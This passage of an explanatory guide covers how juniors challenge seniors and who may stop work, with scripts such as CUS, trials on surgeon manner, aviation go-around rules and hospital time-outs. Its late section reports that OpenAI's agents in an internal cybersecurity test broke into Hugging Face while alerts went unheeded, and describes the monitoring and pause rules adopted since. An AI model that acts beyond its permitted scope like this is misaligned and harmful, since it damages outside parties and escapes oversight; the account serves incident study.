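CUS is shorter, with three statements: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". A tutorial from the WFSA, the world federation of anaesthetists' societies, attributes it to United Airlines and says the S stands for "scared". According to *Tool: CUS* from AHRQ, the US health agency behind TeamSTEPPS, someone should notify a supervisor if the team still doesn't acknowledge the safety issue. The American Hospital Association's *CUS* page goes further and has the speaker say they need to "stop the line".

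The two-challenge rule, which also comes from aviation, sets how many times to raise a concern before taking other action. CRICO, a medical malpractice insurer, explains that a co-pilot who is still worried about safety after the second challenge may take over the controls. A nurse can't take over an operation, so in the hospital version the challenger gets help from a third party. AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule* adds that the person who receives a challenge must acknowledge it, and that a challenger who goes up the chain of command must tell the whole team.

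Advocacy with inquiry came from research on organisational behaviour, and the Center for Medical Simulation brought it into medical training. The speaker describes what they saw, explains why it worries them, and asks for the other person's view. In one of CRICO's examples, a nurse tells a surgeon that the instrument he dropped was below his waist, and that he may have contaminated himself and should change. The nurse then asks, "What do you think?" The method has no final step, so CRICO combines it with the two-challenge rule.

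The schemes fit together quite well because they cover different stages of a challenge. Advocacy with inquiry gives the speaker a good first sentence, PACE and CUS make the next ones stronger, and the two-challenge rule sets the point at which the speaker should act instead of challenging again. CUS is the easiest to remember but leaves out the most. Someone who says only "I'm concerned" hasn't given a fact, a proposed action or a question.

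### A doubt about the side

In the WFSA tutorial, a first-year resident, Dr Harvey, is assisting Dr Smith, a surgeon with 15 years at the hospital who runs the residency programme. They are about to repair a hernia on the right. The patient is already under anaesthetic when Harvey notices that the mark is on the left. In the dialogue below, Smith's claim to have checked the side with a nurse comes from the tutorial, and the rest is invented.

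| Step | Harvey | Smith's possible answer | What Harvey does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Dr Smith, the consent form says right, but the mark is on the left. Which side are we doing?" | "Show me." | Checks the form, notes and scan with Smith before anyone cuts. |
| | | "The plan changed this morning. There's a newer form behind that one." | Reads it. If it says left and the notes agree, thanks Smith and carries on. |
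| | | "It's fine," or no answer. | Moves to the alert. |
| Alert | "I'm concerned that we're about to operate on the wrong side. I'd like us to look at the scan. Can we do that now?" | "Once the drapes are on." | Agrees, but sets a limit aloud: "Before the incision, then." |
| | | "I checked the side with the nurse when I marked it." | Asks what they checked it against. If Smith can't say, moves to the challenge. |
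| Challenge | To the whole room: "I'm not comfortable starting. The form says right, and I've seen nothing that says left. Please don't cut until we've checked." | "All right, put the scan up." | Checks it with the team. |
| | | "We've been through this." | Shows the senior resident the notes and scan, and they raise it together. |
| Emergency | "Stop. This is a safety issue. The form says right, and we're about to cut on the left." | Smith stops. | Waits until the team has settled the side. |
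| | | Smith reaches for the scalpel. | Asks the nurse not to hand it over, and has someone call the supervisor. |

The answer about the nurse is the hardest to deal with because it sounds like evidence. Two people agreed on the side, but both may have relied on the same wrong entry in the operating list, so Harvey needs to know what they looked at.

If the scalpel is already at the skin, Harvey should skip the lower steps and say "Stop." Many airline pilots learn a similar ladder, in which they ask, suggest, direct and then take over. OPSGROUP's *How many pilots can stick their hand up* explains that the choice of step depends on how much time is left.

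### How a challenge goes wrong

A hint can be mistaken for small talk. The usual sign is that the other person agrees but does nothing, as with the captain's "Yeah" about the icicles. The speaker should then add the missing parts, especially the action they want taken.

A bare question tends to get a reassuring answer. When the nurse in the endoscopy example asked whether everything was OK, the doctor said, "No problems." CRICO warns that such a question makes the listener guess why the speaker is asking. A speaker can check whether the answer contained a fact that bears on the worry. "There's 80" was a fact, but it didn't settle whether the engine reading was right.

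Many people give up after one try, as some of the juniors in Erlangen did. It makes sense to stop after learning something new, but not just because the leader sounds confident. Besco quotes a rule that was in American Airlines' manual for decades. The captain could disregard the first officer's advice, but the first officer remained responsible for "always offering such advice", however often the captain ignored it. Besco notes that the rule also prevented a captain from ordering the first officer to be quiet.

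The opposite mistake is to use the top step for minor problems. If a nurse says "this is a safety issue" about an untidy trolley, colleagues will learn to keep working when they hear the phrase. AHRQ advises reserving the two-challenge rule for situations with a high risk of harm. CRICO adds that at critical moments in a procedure, concerns that involve no immediate threat should wait briefly, because interrupting could be distracting.

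A team that wants to hear about unlikely dangers has to expect quite a few mistaken challenges. These do little harm if the speaker starts with a fact that others can check. AHRQ gives an example in which an aide stops a colleague from serving a regular meal to a woman who has just had a tooth out. The colleague says the aide is wrong, because the menu card says "regular diet". The aide explains that the nurse has since asked for soft food, and he takes the tray back to ask his supervisor. Both had a reason to be confident, and they could sort out the disagreement because each stated that reason.

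A mistaken challenge is more disruptive the further a junior escalates it. If the oxygen sensor had just slipped off the patient's finger, the nurse who pulled out the endoscope would have interrupted the procedure for nothing. A junior who turns out to be wrong should say so plainly ("Thanks, I hadn't seen the new form"), so that everyone knows the matter is closed.

### Do scripts sound artificial?

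Set phrases for challenging someone are useful because they sound slightly unnatural, though people may feel silly using them. Everyone who hears one can tell that the rules of the conversation have changed. AHRQ compares the CUS words to "danger" and "caution" signs. Besco gives the example of a fighter pilot who hears "Lead, Break Hard Right" and turns at once, without wondering about the speaker's rank or manners.

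Seniors have to learn the CUS phrases along with juniors, because a surgeon who has never heard of CUS may take "I'm concerned" as a passing remark. A team can also choose its own phrases. According to CRICO, staff on some clinical units ask for a "clarification" or an "update" when a patient is listening, then step out of earshot to talk. Whether people go on to use the phrases they learn depends heavily on how they practise.

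## How a leader invites a challenge and answers it

A junior's set phrase achieves little unless the leader responds to it, and the leader also strongly influences whether the junior uses it at all. A leader who takes challenges well makes speaking up less risky and more likely to change something. To hear from juniors who would otherwise defer, the leader also has to make them form their own views.

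### The steps in order

Suppose Dr Smith, the surgeon in the WFSA tutorial who marked the wrong side, wanted the team to catch such mistakes. The lines below are invented.

| Step | What Smith might say | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Brief the team and say what could go wrong | "We're here for a hernia repair. The mistake I'd worry about most is the wrong side. If the form, the mark and the scan don't all agree, we don't start." | Makes a later objection part of the plan |
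| Ask named people before giving a view | "Dr Harvey, which side does the scan show?" | Gets a judgment that doesn't depend on Smith's |
| Admit a specific limit | "I marked him at the end of a long clinic, without the scan in front of me." | Gives the team a reason to doubt |
| Thank the person who challenges | "Thank you. Let's stop and look." | Lowers the cost of speaking |
| Answer with a reason | "You're right. I took the side from the operating list, and the list is wrong." | Shows that speaking had an effect |
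| Do the same when the challenge was wrong | "Thank you. There's a newer form behind that one, and it says left. Have a look." | Keeps the next challenge coming |

A leader has to do most of the inviting before the work starts. *Leadership and member voice in action teams* points out that preparation and action make different demands on a team, and that its members may have little history of working together. If an airline captain and first officer met only an hour ago, the first officer has little besides the briefing to judge the captain by. Once a complication arises, there may be no time for discussion. Rosell, Kitchener and Rosell (2025), in *Creating safe atmospheres in surgery*, interviewed 60 people who worked in or around British operating theatres. The interviewees accepted that one person must sometimes take control and simply give directions.

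A useful warning names the mistake and the sign of it. If a surgeon says only "speak up if you see anything", the junior has to decide what is worth mentioning. "Tell me if the pressure drops below 90" is a specific task, and even a junior who trusts the surgeon completely will probably read out a number when asked to.

A leader who gives a view first can't easily tell agreement from deference. Deference can also leave a bad plan unchallenged. Suppose three juniors each have an even chance of noticing that a plan is wrong. If they answer independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If the leader speaks first and half of those who would have objected defer instead, each junior's chance of objecting falls to 25%, and the chance that at least one objects falls to 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. These numbers are made up, and real colleagues tend to miss the same things,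 which would lower both figures.

Juniors can also defer to one another, so the least senior person should usually answer first. If there is time, everyone can write down an answer before anyone speaks. Direct tests of speaking order in cockpits or operating rooms are hard to find, but some teams already do something similar. Rosell and colleagues interviewed a member of theatre staff who had seen leaders ask a medical student for any issues during the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. Asking a named person also means that nobody can leave the question for someone else to answer.

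Admitting a limit is harder for many seniors. In *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, Pack, Columbus and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff on the maternity unit of a Canadian teaching hospital. One resident said the most welcoming trait a senior could have was a willingness to acknowledge grey areas. But an obstetrician said that medicine expects doctors to be perfect, and remembered believing as a trainee that the surgeons always knew the next step. The admission should be specific, because "We all make mistakes" gives the team nothing to look out for. A surgeon who hasn't used a new stapler since the spring can say so and ask the nurse to watch that step.

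Thanking someone for a challenge matters mainly because it encourages the next one. Pack and colleagues cite earlier research in which nurses were more likely to speak up if people had responded well the last time. Unlike thanks, a reason gives the challenger something to check. One nurse in their interviews doubted an obstetrician's plan and regained confidence after hearing the reasons for it, even though the plan didn't change. The nurse added that doctors usually explain their thinking to the patient, so nurses learn it only by overhearing.

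Even an unlikely concern can be worth hearing, so leaders should expect most challenges to be mistaken. A leader who is gracious only when the junior is right will be ungracious most of the time. A leader can be gracious without giving in, and changing the plan after every objection would make juniors reluctant to raise weak objections.

### Two experiments on the senior's manner

Two research teams tested whether a senior's manner affects how juniors respond to a mistake. Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, used a simulator to teach medical students to seal blood vessels by burning tissue before cutting it. The students then assisted a senior surgeon who followed one of two scripts and eventually told them to cut without burning. Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015), in *Power and conflict*, put residents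 in an airway emergency with a consultant anaesthetist who was secretly working for the researchers. Both teams randomly assigned the juniors to one of two styles of senior behaviour.

| | Barzallo Salazar and colleagues | Friedman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 55 medical students | 34 residents |
| Setting | Simulated keyhole removal of a fallopian tube | Simulated airway emergency |
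| Welcoming senior | "Your opinion is important." | Open and inclusive |
| Unwelcoming senior | "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." | Strict and exclusive |
| Mistakes | One order to cut without burning | Four chances to challenge clearly wrong decisions |
| Measure | Whether the student questioned the order and did not cut | A score for how well the resident challenged |
| Result with the welcoming senior | 23 of 28 spoke up (82%) | Highest median score 3.5 |
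| Result with the unwelcoming senior | 8 of 27 spoke up (30%) | Highest median score 3.0 |

The difference among the students was very unlikely to be due to chance. Among the residents it was not statistically significant, and Friedman and colleagues concluded that the consultant's behaviour had no significant effect. They were more struck by how poorly the residents in both groups challenged the consultant.

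The results conflict less than the two conclusions do. The residents' scores also favoured the open consultant, with a p-value of 0.06. If manner made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cut-off. Nobody with the open consultant scored below 2.5, while about a quarter of those with the strict one scored 2.2 or less. An open manner may therefore have helped the quietest residents most, but this pattern was noticed afterwards in a small group.

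Sample size explains part of the gap. A trial of 34 people would probably have detected an effect on the residents as large as the one on the students, so the residents' result is good evidence against an effect that large. But the trial would have missed an effect half that size more often than not, so the result does little to rule out a moderate one.

The tasks also differed in ways that probably mattered. The students had just learned one rule, and the surgeon told them to break it themselves. They could be nearly certain they were right, and could prevent the harm by doing nothing. The residents had to challenge someone else's decisions during a crisis, and the researchers graded how well they did it. A friendly consultant may make residents more willing to object but no better at it.

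Experience could also have pushed the results in the same direction. A medical student who has never met the surgeon has little except the script to judge by, so a few sentences can greatly change the student's expectations. Residents have dealt with many consultants, and ten pleasant minutes with one may not outweigh that experience. This is a guess, because neither experiment compared students with residents on the same task.

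The severity of the mistake is a less convincing explanation, because neither group challenged well. A patient in an airway emergency could die within minutes, and if that danger were enough to make residents speak up whatever the consultant was like, both groups should have challenged well.

Barzallo Salazar and colleagues did not test students with a neutral surgeon, so the gap of 52 percentage points could come from the encouragement, the discouragement or both. The discouraging surgeon's line, "Save questions for next time", comes close to an order to keep quiet. If most of the effect came from that line, a hospital would gain a lot by stopping its rudest surgeons and rather little by teaching the polite ones to say that opinions are important. An experiment with encouraging, neutral and discouraging scripts, run on both students and residents, would largely settle this. In the meantime,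 leaders have good reason to avoid discouraging remarks, but they should not count on a welcoming manner alone, since five of the 28 encouraged students still failed to speak up.

### Who hears the invitation

The same words from a leader can affect doctors and nurses differently. Weiss, Kolbe and colleagues (2018), in *We can do it! Inclusive leader language promotes voice behavior*, studied 126 nurses, residents and senior physicians who managed medical emergencies in 26 teams. They counted how often the physician leader said "we" and how often the leader explicitly invited or appreciated contributions, then compared both counts with how much the others spoke up. The leader's use of "we" was more strongly linked to speaking up among residents, and explicit invitations were more strongly linked to it among nurses.

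Their explanation is that residents belong to the leader's profession and nurses don't, so a physician's "we" automatically includes a resident, but a nurse may hear it as "we doctors". In her doctoral thesis, *Speaking up for patient safety*, Weiss (2014) reported a similar pattern in 27 teams facing simulated emergencies. The more the leader said "we", the more willing residents were to speak up afterwards. The same was true of nurses only if they felt close to physicians as a group. Among nurses who felt very distant from physicians, more use of "we" was associated with less willingness to speak up.

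The two analyses may share some of the same teams, so they may not be independent evidence. The leaders also chose their own words, so those who say "we" may be better leaders in other ways, and a team that talks a lot may draw more invitations out of its leader. Still, asking a nurse directly, by name, takes little effort, and a surgeon who wants to hear from one should do that rather than assume that a friendly "we" is enough.

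Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, introduced the term "leader inclusiveness" for words and deeds that invite and appreciate other people's contributions. They surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 newborn intensive care units in the United States and Canada. Physicians felt the most psychological safety, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists. The gap between physicians and the rest was smaller in units where the physicians in charge were more inclusive, mostly because the lower-status staff felt safer there.

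Differences in leader inclusiveness statistically accounted for 55% of the differences in psychological safety between units. This relationship is very strong, and probably stronger than leaders' real effect on their staff. Mostly the same people rated both in one questionnaire, and someone who likes working on a unit will tend to rate both highly. Leaders can also more easily include colleagues who already speak freely. The survey asked whether people felt able to raise problems, but didn't observe whether they corrected physicians.

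Later studies report similar results but do not remove these doubts. *Linking leader inclusiveness to work unit performance* analyses data from a large hospital and reports the same association, which was stronger in units that performed badly. Carnegie Mellon University describes another study of intensive care teams with a similar result. Taya Cohen, a researcher there, recommends asking for input, explaining the reasons for key decisions and admitting uncertainty. *Antecedents of Workplace Psychological Safety in Public Safety and Frontline Healthcare*, a review of research on high-risk jobs, found only five studies of leader inclusiveness and psychological safety in teams.

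### United 232

CRM instructors often teach United Airlines Flight 232 as an example of a captain who sought help from everyone he could. On 19 July 1989, the DC-10's tail engine broke apart at 37,000 feet with 296 people on board. Debris cut the hydraulic lines, disabling the pilots' controls. The crew radioed the airline's maintenance staff, who had no procedure for a total hydraulic failure because the airline had thought it too unlikely.

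Dennis Fitch, a United training captain travelling as a passenger, offered his help through a flight attendant, and the crew invited him into the cockpit. Captain Al Haynes asked him to go back and check through the cabin windows whether the control surfaces on the wings were moving. They weren't, so Haynes had him work the throttles. By varying the power of the two remaining engines, Fitch could steer the aircraft approximately and reduce its constant rise and fall.

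Seconds before touchdown at Sioux City, Iowa, Haynes and the first officer told Fitch to close the throttles. Fitch refused, saying he couldn't because the power was "what's turning ya", and the first officer accepted his reason with "Okay." The aircraft broke up on the runway and burned, killing 112 people, but 184 survived. Experienced test pilots who tried the same approach in simulators never managed a survivable landing.

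The story is weaker evidence for CRM than it sounds. Nobody knows how the flight would have ended under a captain who consulted less, and the simulator attempts show how hard the landing was, but not that consultation made the difference. Fitch was also an extraordinary passenger. He had about 23,000 hours of flying experience and had practised for this kind of failure in a simulator after studying an earlier crash. A captain who consulted just as well but had no Fitch on board might have lost everyone, and instructors would be much less likely to tell that story as a success.

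Listening was also easy for Haynes on Flight 232, because he knew he had no solution and an offer of help didn't threaten any plan of his. The captain of Flight 173 had a plan and apparently thought it was working. A leader's openness matters most in that situation, when the leader feels sure and a junior has to say that something is wrong.

### Invitations that change nothing

Many leaders say that their door is always open but do nothing more to invite challenges. Pack and colleagues tested what such leaders can expect. Thirteen obstetricians each took part in a simulated delivery with colleagues, having secretly agreed to make five mistakes. They responded late to an urgent call, misjudged the baby's position, skipped safety steps before a forceps delivery, ordered a drug that is dangerous for people with asthma, and left during the crisis. The researchers told them to behave as they might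 on a bad night, without bullying anyone.

Most of the obstetricians thought they were approachable and expected their colleagues to object to mistakes, but the teams in the simulation often went along with them. One obstetrician kept thinking about it afterwards and wondered whether residents were scared to disagree. The researchers used the simulation to prompt discussion and didn't report how many mistakes went unchallenged, but their study shows that leaders can be badly wrong about how their colleagues will behave.

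Juniors judged whether these obstetricians were approachable partly by whether they were around and willing to talk. The obstetricians had thought it was enough not to be nasty. One resident described leaving the hospital and seeing the obstetrician on call drive back into the car park, and said this was not someone they would feel comfortable contacting. Another obstetrician had a better way to show she was available. At the start of a shift, she told residents to phone if they were unsure or even just wondering about something, and not to worry about waking her.

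A leader can also invite a challenge too late. If a surgeon picks up the scalpel and asks, "Everyone happy?", an objection will delay the operation and probably won't change the plan, so the surgeon learns very little from the team's silence. A leader who has already decided should say so and ask a question whose answer can still be useful, such as "What would be the first sign that this plan is failing?"

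A leader who invites challenges and then reacts badly to them may do more damage than one who never asks. Nembhard and Edmondson argue that an invitation won't overcome differences in status unless the leader also shows appreciation for the response. Their questionnaire combined invitation and appreciation in a single score, so they couldn't test this separately, but interviews support it. A resident told Pack and colleagues that some seniors are frustrated with the situation but respond as if frustrated with the person asking, which discourages residents from contacting them again. Rosell and colleagues call this kind of treatment "diminishing", and a surgeon they interviewed said that people treated this way gradually become less able to respond. News of it also spreads, and a nurse on the maternity unit said that a problem between two people could soon become a problem between two hundred.

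A leader who has snapped at someone can repair some of the damage. One obstetrician who had rushed a patient to the operating room without telling the team why later went back, apologised, and explained the worry. Another tries to work out, before reacting to a challenge, whether the discomfort comes from being questioned or from the difficulty of the case.

Leaders are poor judges of whether they need to change. Nembhard and Edmondson left physicians' ratings out of their measure of inclusiveness because leaders may think they include people who feel excluded. Anyone assessing a leader should likewise ask the juniors, preferably anonymously, or run a planted-error test.

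Some seniors won't respond to any of this. A theatre nurse told Rosell and colleagues about a man whose behaviour was upsetting new staff. The lead nurse told him that if he didn't behave, she would take all of them out of the room. The nurse who told the story thought this had repaired the atmosphere. A surgeon can't operate without nurses, so the lead nurse had a power that most juniors lack.

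## How to decide who may stop the work

The lead nurse who threatened to take her staff out of the room could have halted the operation without persuading the surgeon. An organisation can give other people a similar power by rule. Stop authority is the recognised right of a named person, or of anyone on the team, to halt the work without first winning the argument. A junior who has it needs only to point out that a condition for carrying on hasn't been met or, under some rules, to say "stop".

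In the earlier formula, stop authority mainly raises q, the chance that speaking changes the outcome, because the work stops whatever the senior thinks. It may also lower K, the harm to the speaker, because the junior is applying a rule rather than judging the senior. It does little for a junior who defers to the surgeon or hasn't noticed the problem.

A stop rule has to settle five things. The example below is an invented rule for Dr Smith's hernia operation.

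| Choice | Possible rule | What may happen if nobody settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop | Anyone in the room, including students | Juniors assume that the right belongs to someone more senior |
| On what trigger | The form, the mark and the scan don't all agree | The team argues about whether the mismatch is serious |
| For how long | Until two people have read all three aloud | A stop looks like an open-ended delay, so people hesitate to call one |
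| Who may restart | Smith, once the person who called the stop has seen the evidence | Smith says "It's fine" and carries on |
| What happens when nobody is sure | No incision | The operation goes ahead because everyone is ready |

The default in the last row determines who has to produce the evidence. Without a rule, work tends to continue while whoever has a doubt must prove it is justified. If the default is to stop, whoever wants to continue must show that it is safe.

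### Go-arounds

A flight crew can stop a landing, climb away and try again, which pilots call a go-around. Airlines decide in advance when crews must do this. Their rules usually require a go-around if the approach is unstable at a certain height, typically 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, or becomes unstable below it. An approach is stable if the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, and set up for landing.

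*Go-Around Callout and Immediate Response* (2010), a bulletin from the European aviation regulator EASA, supports the FAA's advice that either pilot may call a go-around and that the pilot flying must then carry it out at once. The FAA accepts that crews can settle some matters by consensus, but it wants go-around calls followed "without question".

The advice followed a 2007 accident in which the first officer was landing an Embraer ERJ-170 in snow. At 80 feet, the captain said he couldn't see the end of the runway and told the first officer, "let's go [around]". The first officer replied that he could see it and continued, and the aircraft ran off the end. The captain had the rank and the willingness to speak, but the airline's CRM training hadn't told pilots that either of them could call a go-around, and the first officer seems to have taken the captain's call as an opinion to weigh against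 his own.

The pilots' federation, IFALPA, is less categorical. Its *Go-Around, Missed Approach, and Balked Landings* keeps the captain's final say here too, but adds that any crew member should feel free to call for a go-around. It is unclear what happens if the first officer calls for one and the captain disagrees. An airline could resolve this by requiring the crew to climb away first, then letting the captain decide whether to try again or land elsewhere.

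Crews rarely abandon an unstable approach and go around. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, report that 3.5–4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95–97% of these to landing. In the United States, CAST's *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024), by a joint government and industry safety team, puts the go-around rate below 5% for unstable approaches and at 18% for the most extreme ones. A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their crews go around on close to 100% of unstable approaches, so the usual low rate isn't inevitable.

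Rank seems to explain only part of this. Blajev and Curtis drew on a survey in which 2,340 pilots each described either an unstable approach they had continued or a go-around. Those who had continued were more likely to say that the cockpit's authority structure had inhibited them. Only 13% of them recalled anyone prompting a go-around, compared with 56% of those who had gone around. But the two groups rated their general willingness to challenge a colleague almost identically.

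Pilots describing a continued approach and those describing a go-around differed much more on how dangerous the situation had seemed. The survey randomly assigned pilots who had experienced both to describe one or the other. On a six-point scale of risk, the continued approaches averaged 2.4 and the go-arounds 4.2. Pilots who had continued also tended to think their company's criteria were unrealistic. Most of them probably weren't suppressing a serious worry.

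These accounts are from memory, however, and a safe landing may make an approach seem less risky afterwards. The figures on prompting also don't show that a prompt causes a go-around, because a go-around usually starts with someone calling for it.

Blajev and Curtis recommend several changes that don't depend on anyone feeling worried. One is to have pilots make certain calls every time, rather than only when something is wrong. If the monitoring pilot speaks up only about an unstable approach, silence could mean that all is well, that the pilot missed the problem, or that the pilot is afraid of the captain. If the pilot must always say "stable" or "unstable", silence is a warning. Blajev and Curtis also favour automatic alerts, which may be the most effective single measure, and want managers to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew.

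They also propose separating the point at which an approach should be stable from the point at which the crew must abandon it. Air Canada tried this, according to its slides *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)*. The airline kept its targets at 1,000 and 500 feet but set a firm limit at 200 feet, so that crews had time to correct a deviation. It reports a 74% fall in unstable approaches that crews continued to landing, though the rates on the same slide, 1.10 in 2019 and 0.36 more recently, imply 67%. Some of the fall may come from the new definition, if approaches that stabilize between 500 and 200 feet no longer count as unstable. The airline also introduced the change during the pandemic, when much else about flying was different.

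The slides contain stronger evidence for choosing triggers carefully. Between 2021 and 2023, Air Canada recorded 153 landings more than 3,000 feet down the runway, but only two beyond its new limit, which depends on the aircraft's performance and is never more than 4,000 feet. A limit of 3,000 feet would have required 153 go-arounds, and pilots would probably have thought many of them pointless. An airline can enforce a limit much more easily if crews rarely cross it and agree that it matters.

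### Pauses and stops in hospitals

Before the first incision, many surgical teams hold a time-out, a short pause to confirm the patient, the operation and the side. Because the pause is routine, a junior can raise a doubt then without having to halt the work. Many hospitals also have a "stop the line" policy, named after the assembly line, which lets staff halt the work at any other time.

Under Brigham and Women's Faulkner Hospital's *Stop the Line process designed to protect patients*, all employees, students and volunteers may stop the work, and whoever is treating the patient should stop at once and respond. Los Angeles Medical Center (2017) also lets all staff intervene immediately, but its policy defines the two-challenge rule as the tool for stopping the line. A nurse could reasonably wonder whether she has to challenge the surgeon twice before stopping the work. A hospital that combines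 immediate intervention with the two-challenge rule should make clear that nobody has to wait when harm is imminent.

Stopping work is easiest when the trigger is a plain fact. Houston Methodist's *Stop the Line* describes a staff member who was packing a blood sample for a scan and noticed that the patient's name didn't match the sticker. He and a colleague decided to discard the sample and draw the blood again. Nobody had to criticise a senior's judgment, and it was obvious when work could resume.

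Some organisations make such a check a "red rule". ECRI's *Some Red Rules Shouldn't Rule in Hospitals* gives the example of a factory where anyone can stop the line if a component hasn't passed inspection. The line stays stopped, whatever the cost, until someone inspects or replaces the component. This approach doesn't suit every hospital rule. A surgeon may have good reason to skip a step if a patient is bleeding to death, and a rule with many such exceptions soon stops looking absolute.

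*Kaiser hospital vows to enforce Universal Protocol* describes a hospital that suspends the surgeon, the nurses and the anaesthetist if the team skips the time-out or anyone fails to take part. Because everyone faces the penalty, a nurse who is nervous about reminding the surgeon should find it easier to speak up. But it also gives the whole team a reason to hide a missed time-out.

Knowing a rule doesn't ensure that staff follow it. *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams* reports that surgical staff in Zhongshan, China, scored 76% on a test about the time-out procedure but carried it out only 45% of the time. It suggests hierarchy or workflow as possible reasons.

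A team can also hold the time-out and still not know what to do with an objection. In a case from AHRQ PSNet's *Inside Time Out*, an anaesthetist was concerned about a patient's reported allergy and meant to discuss it with the surgeon. He was short of time, partly because the hospital had begun tracking delays, so he and his resident put the patient to sleep before that discussion. He then left to deal with another patient. When a nurse raised the allergy during the time-out, everyone else looked to the resident, a junior who had to answer for an absent senior while the surgical team waited. If the default had been "no incision until the surgeon and the senior anaesthetist have spoken", the resident could have phoned the anaesthetist.

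Some teams require everyone to confirm they are ready before work starts. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Patient Safety on the Road to Zero*, a procedure there begins only after the entire team says so aloud. Someone who is unsure can hold up the procedure by not answering, though people may learn to say "ready" without thinking.

### Errors planted in the time-out

Two surgeons in a German children's surgery department tested how well the time-out catches mistakes. Over 16 months and 1,800 operations, they deliberately read out a wrong name, sex, birthdate, side, site, operation or allergy in 120 randomly chosen cases. The parents had consented to the study, but the rest of the team didn't know about it. If nobody objected by the end of the doctors' part of the time-out, the surgeon corrected the mistake.

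The surgeons had expected their teams to report more than 90% of the errors. The teams reported 65 of the 120, or 54%.

| Who reported the error | Share of the reports |
|---|---|
| Anaesthesiologists | 64% |
| Nurses | 28% |
| Residents | 6% |
| Medical students | 1% |

The residents' 6% means that they made about four of the 65 reports, not that they caught 6% of the errors they heard. A resident who noticed a mistake just after the anaesthetist had pointed it out would have had nothing to add.

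The researchers describe the other 46% of errors as unnoticed, but they recorded only whether someone spoke and didn't ask people afterwards what they had noticed. They acknowledge that they can't tell why the teams missed an error. Some of their results suggest that people failed to notice. Teams caught 77% of the errors about the patient's sex but only 30% of those about age, where the surgeon might describe a ten-year-old as eight or thirteen. The same surgeons were in charge in both cases, so differences in rank can't easily explain the gap. But an obvious error is also easier to mention, because the speaker can be certain of being right.

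The low numbers for residents and students seem more likely to reflect silence, and the researchers suspect that hierarchy contributed. But the anaesthetists spoke straight after the surgeon and had to state the patient's weight and allergies themselves, so they had a reason to know the facts and a chance to mention a mismatch. The study can't separate the effect of their rank from the effect of their role.

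The study also left out the step that might have helped juniors most, when the surgeon asks at the end of a full time-out in this department whether everyone agrees. The surgeons had to correct their planted errors before that point, so the 54% shows how often someone objected without being asked.

A better version would have everyone write down the patient's name, the operation, the side and any allergies before the surgeon reads them out. A resident who wrote "left" but said nothing when the surgeon said "right" either kept quiet about a mismatch or deferred to the surgeon, and asking the resident privately afterwards could help show which. A resident who wrote nothing had no independent knowledge to compare with the surgeon's. That lack of knowledge may be easier for a hospital to fix than the silence, by giving each person an item to check in the original document.

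### An alert at OpenAI

In July 2026, an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Staff had opportunities to stop the work beforehand. OpenAI published a technical report in August that includes some of their decisions:

| Date | What people did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed early warning signs. |
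| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders opened a security incident and took the affected service offline. The leaders responsible for the response did not see the significance of what others had observed. |
| 7 July | Staff resumed the cybersecurity tests. |
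| 11–13 July | The break-in at Hugging Face took place. |
| 19 July | Another alert led staff to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. |

The technical report acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could".

Nothing in the public record shows that anyone kept quiet because of rank. The on-call staff may have thought the alert was unimportant. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, criticises OpenAI's report for leaving out employees' reasoning. OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to examine only 7–13 July,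 a period that excludes the decision of 27 June.

The case is more useful as an example of decision rights and defaults. It isn't clear who made the decision in June. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that there was no need to stop, which suggests that someone else could have decided, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they "determined" it. Whoever decided, the test continued because nobody had found sufficient reason to stop it.

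OpenAI has since reversed that default for the most severe alerts. Its monitoring system now pages staff at any hour, who may end the experiment immediately. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on shutting tests down automatically when nobody answers the page, and on clearer rules about who may pause a run and who may approve a restart.

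This rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June. It would have done so only if the alert had counted as severe and "false positive" had been carefully defined. The June alert was accurate in the sense that staff found the activity and identified its source, but they wrongly judged that it didn't warrant a stop. Under a loose reading of the new rule, responders could still explain where an alert came from and let the run continue. A stricter rule would require them to show that the activity is harmless.

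### What a false stop costs

A rule to stop work when people are unsure will cause many unnecessary stops. In an invented example, a company receives 100 severe alerts a year, two of them real, and each pause costs $20,000 in lost work. A real problem does $5 million of damage, and an immediate pause has a 50% chance of preventing it. Half an hour of checking would clear 90 of the 98 false alerts, but the delay would lower that chance to 40%.

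| Rule | Pauses | Cost of pauses | Expected damage avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pause at once on every alert | 100 | $2.0 million | $5.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Check for 30 minutes, then pause if unsure | 10 | $0.2 million | $4.0 million | $3.8 million |

The half-hour check is the best option, even though eight of the ten pauses are false. If the damage happened faster, so that the delay cut the chance of preventing it to 30%, the net benefit would drop to $2.8 million and an immediate pause would be better. If each pause cost more than $400,000, pausing after the check would cost more than it saved. Short pauses with a clear way to restart are therefore much easier to justify than long ones.

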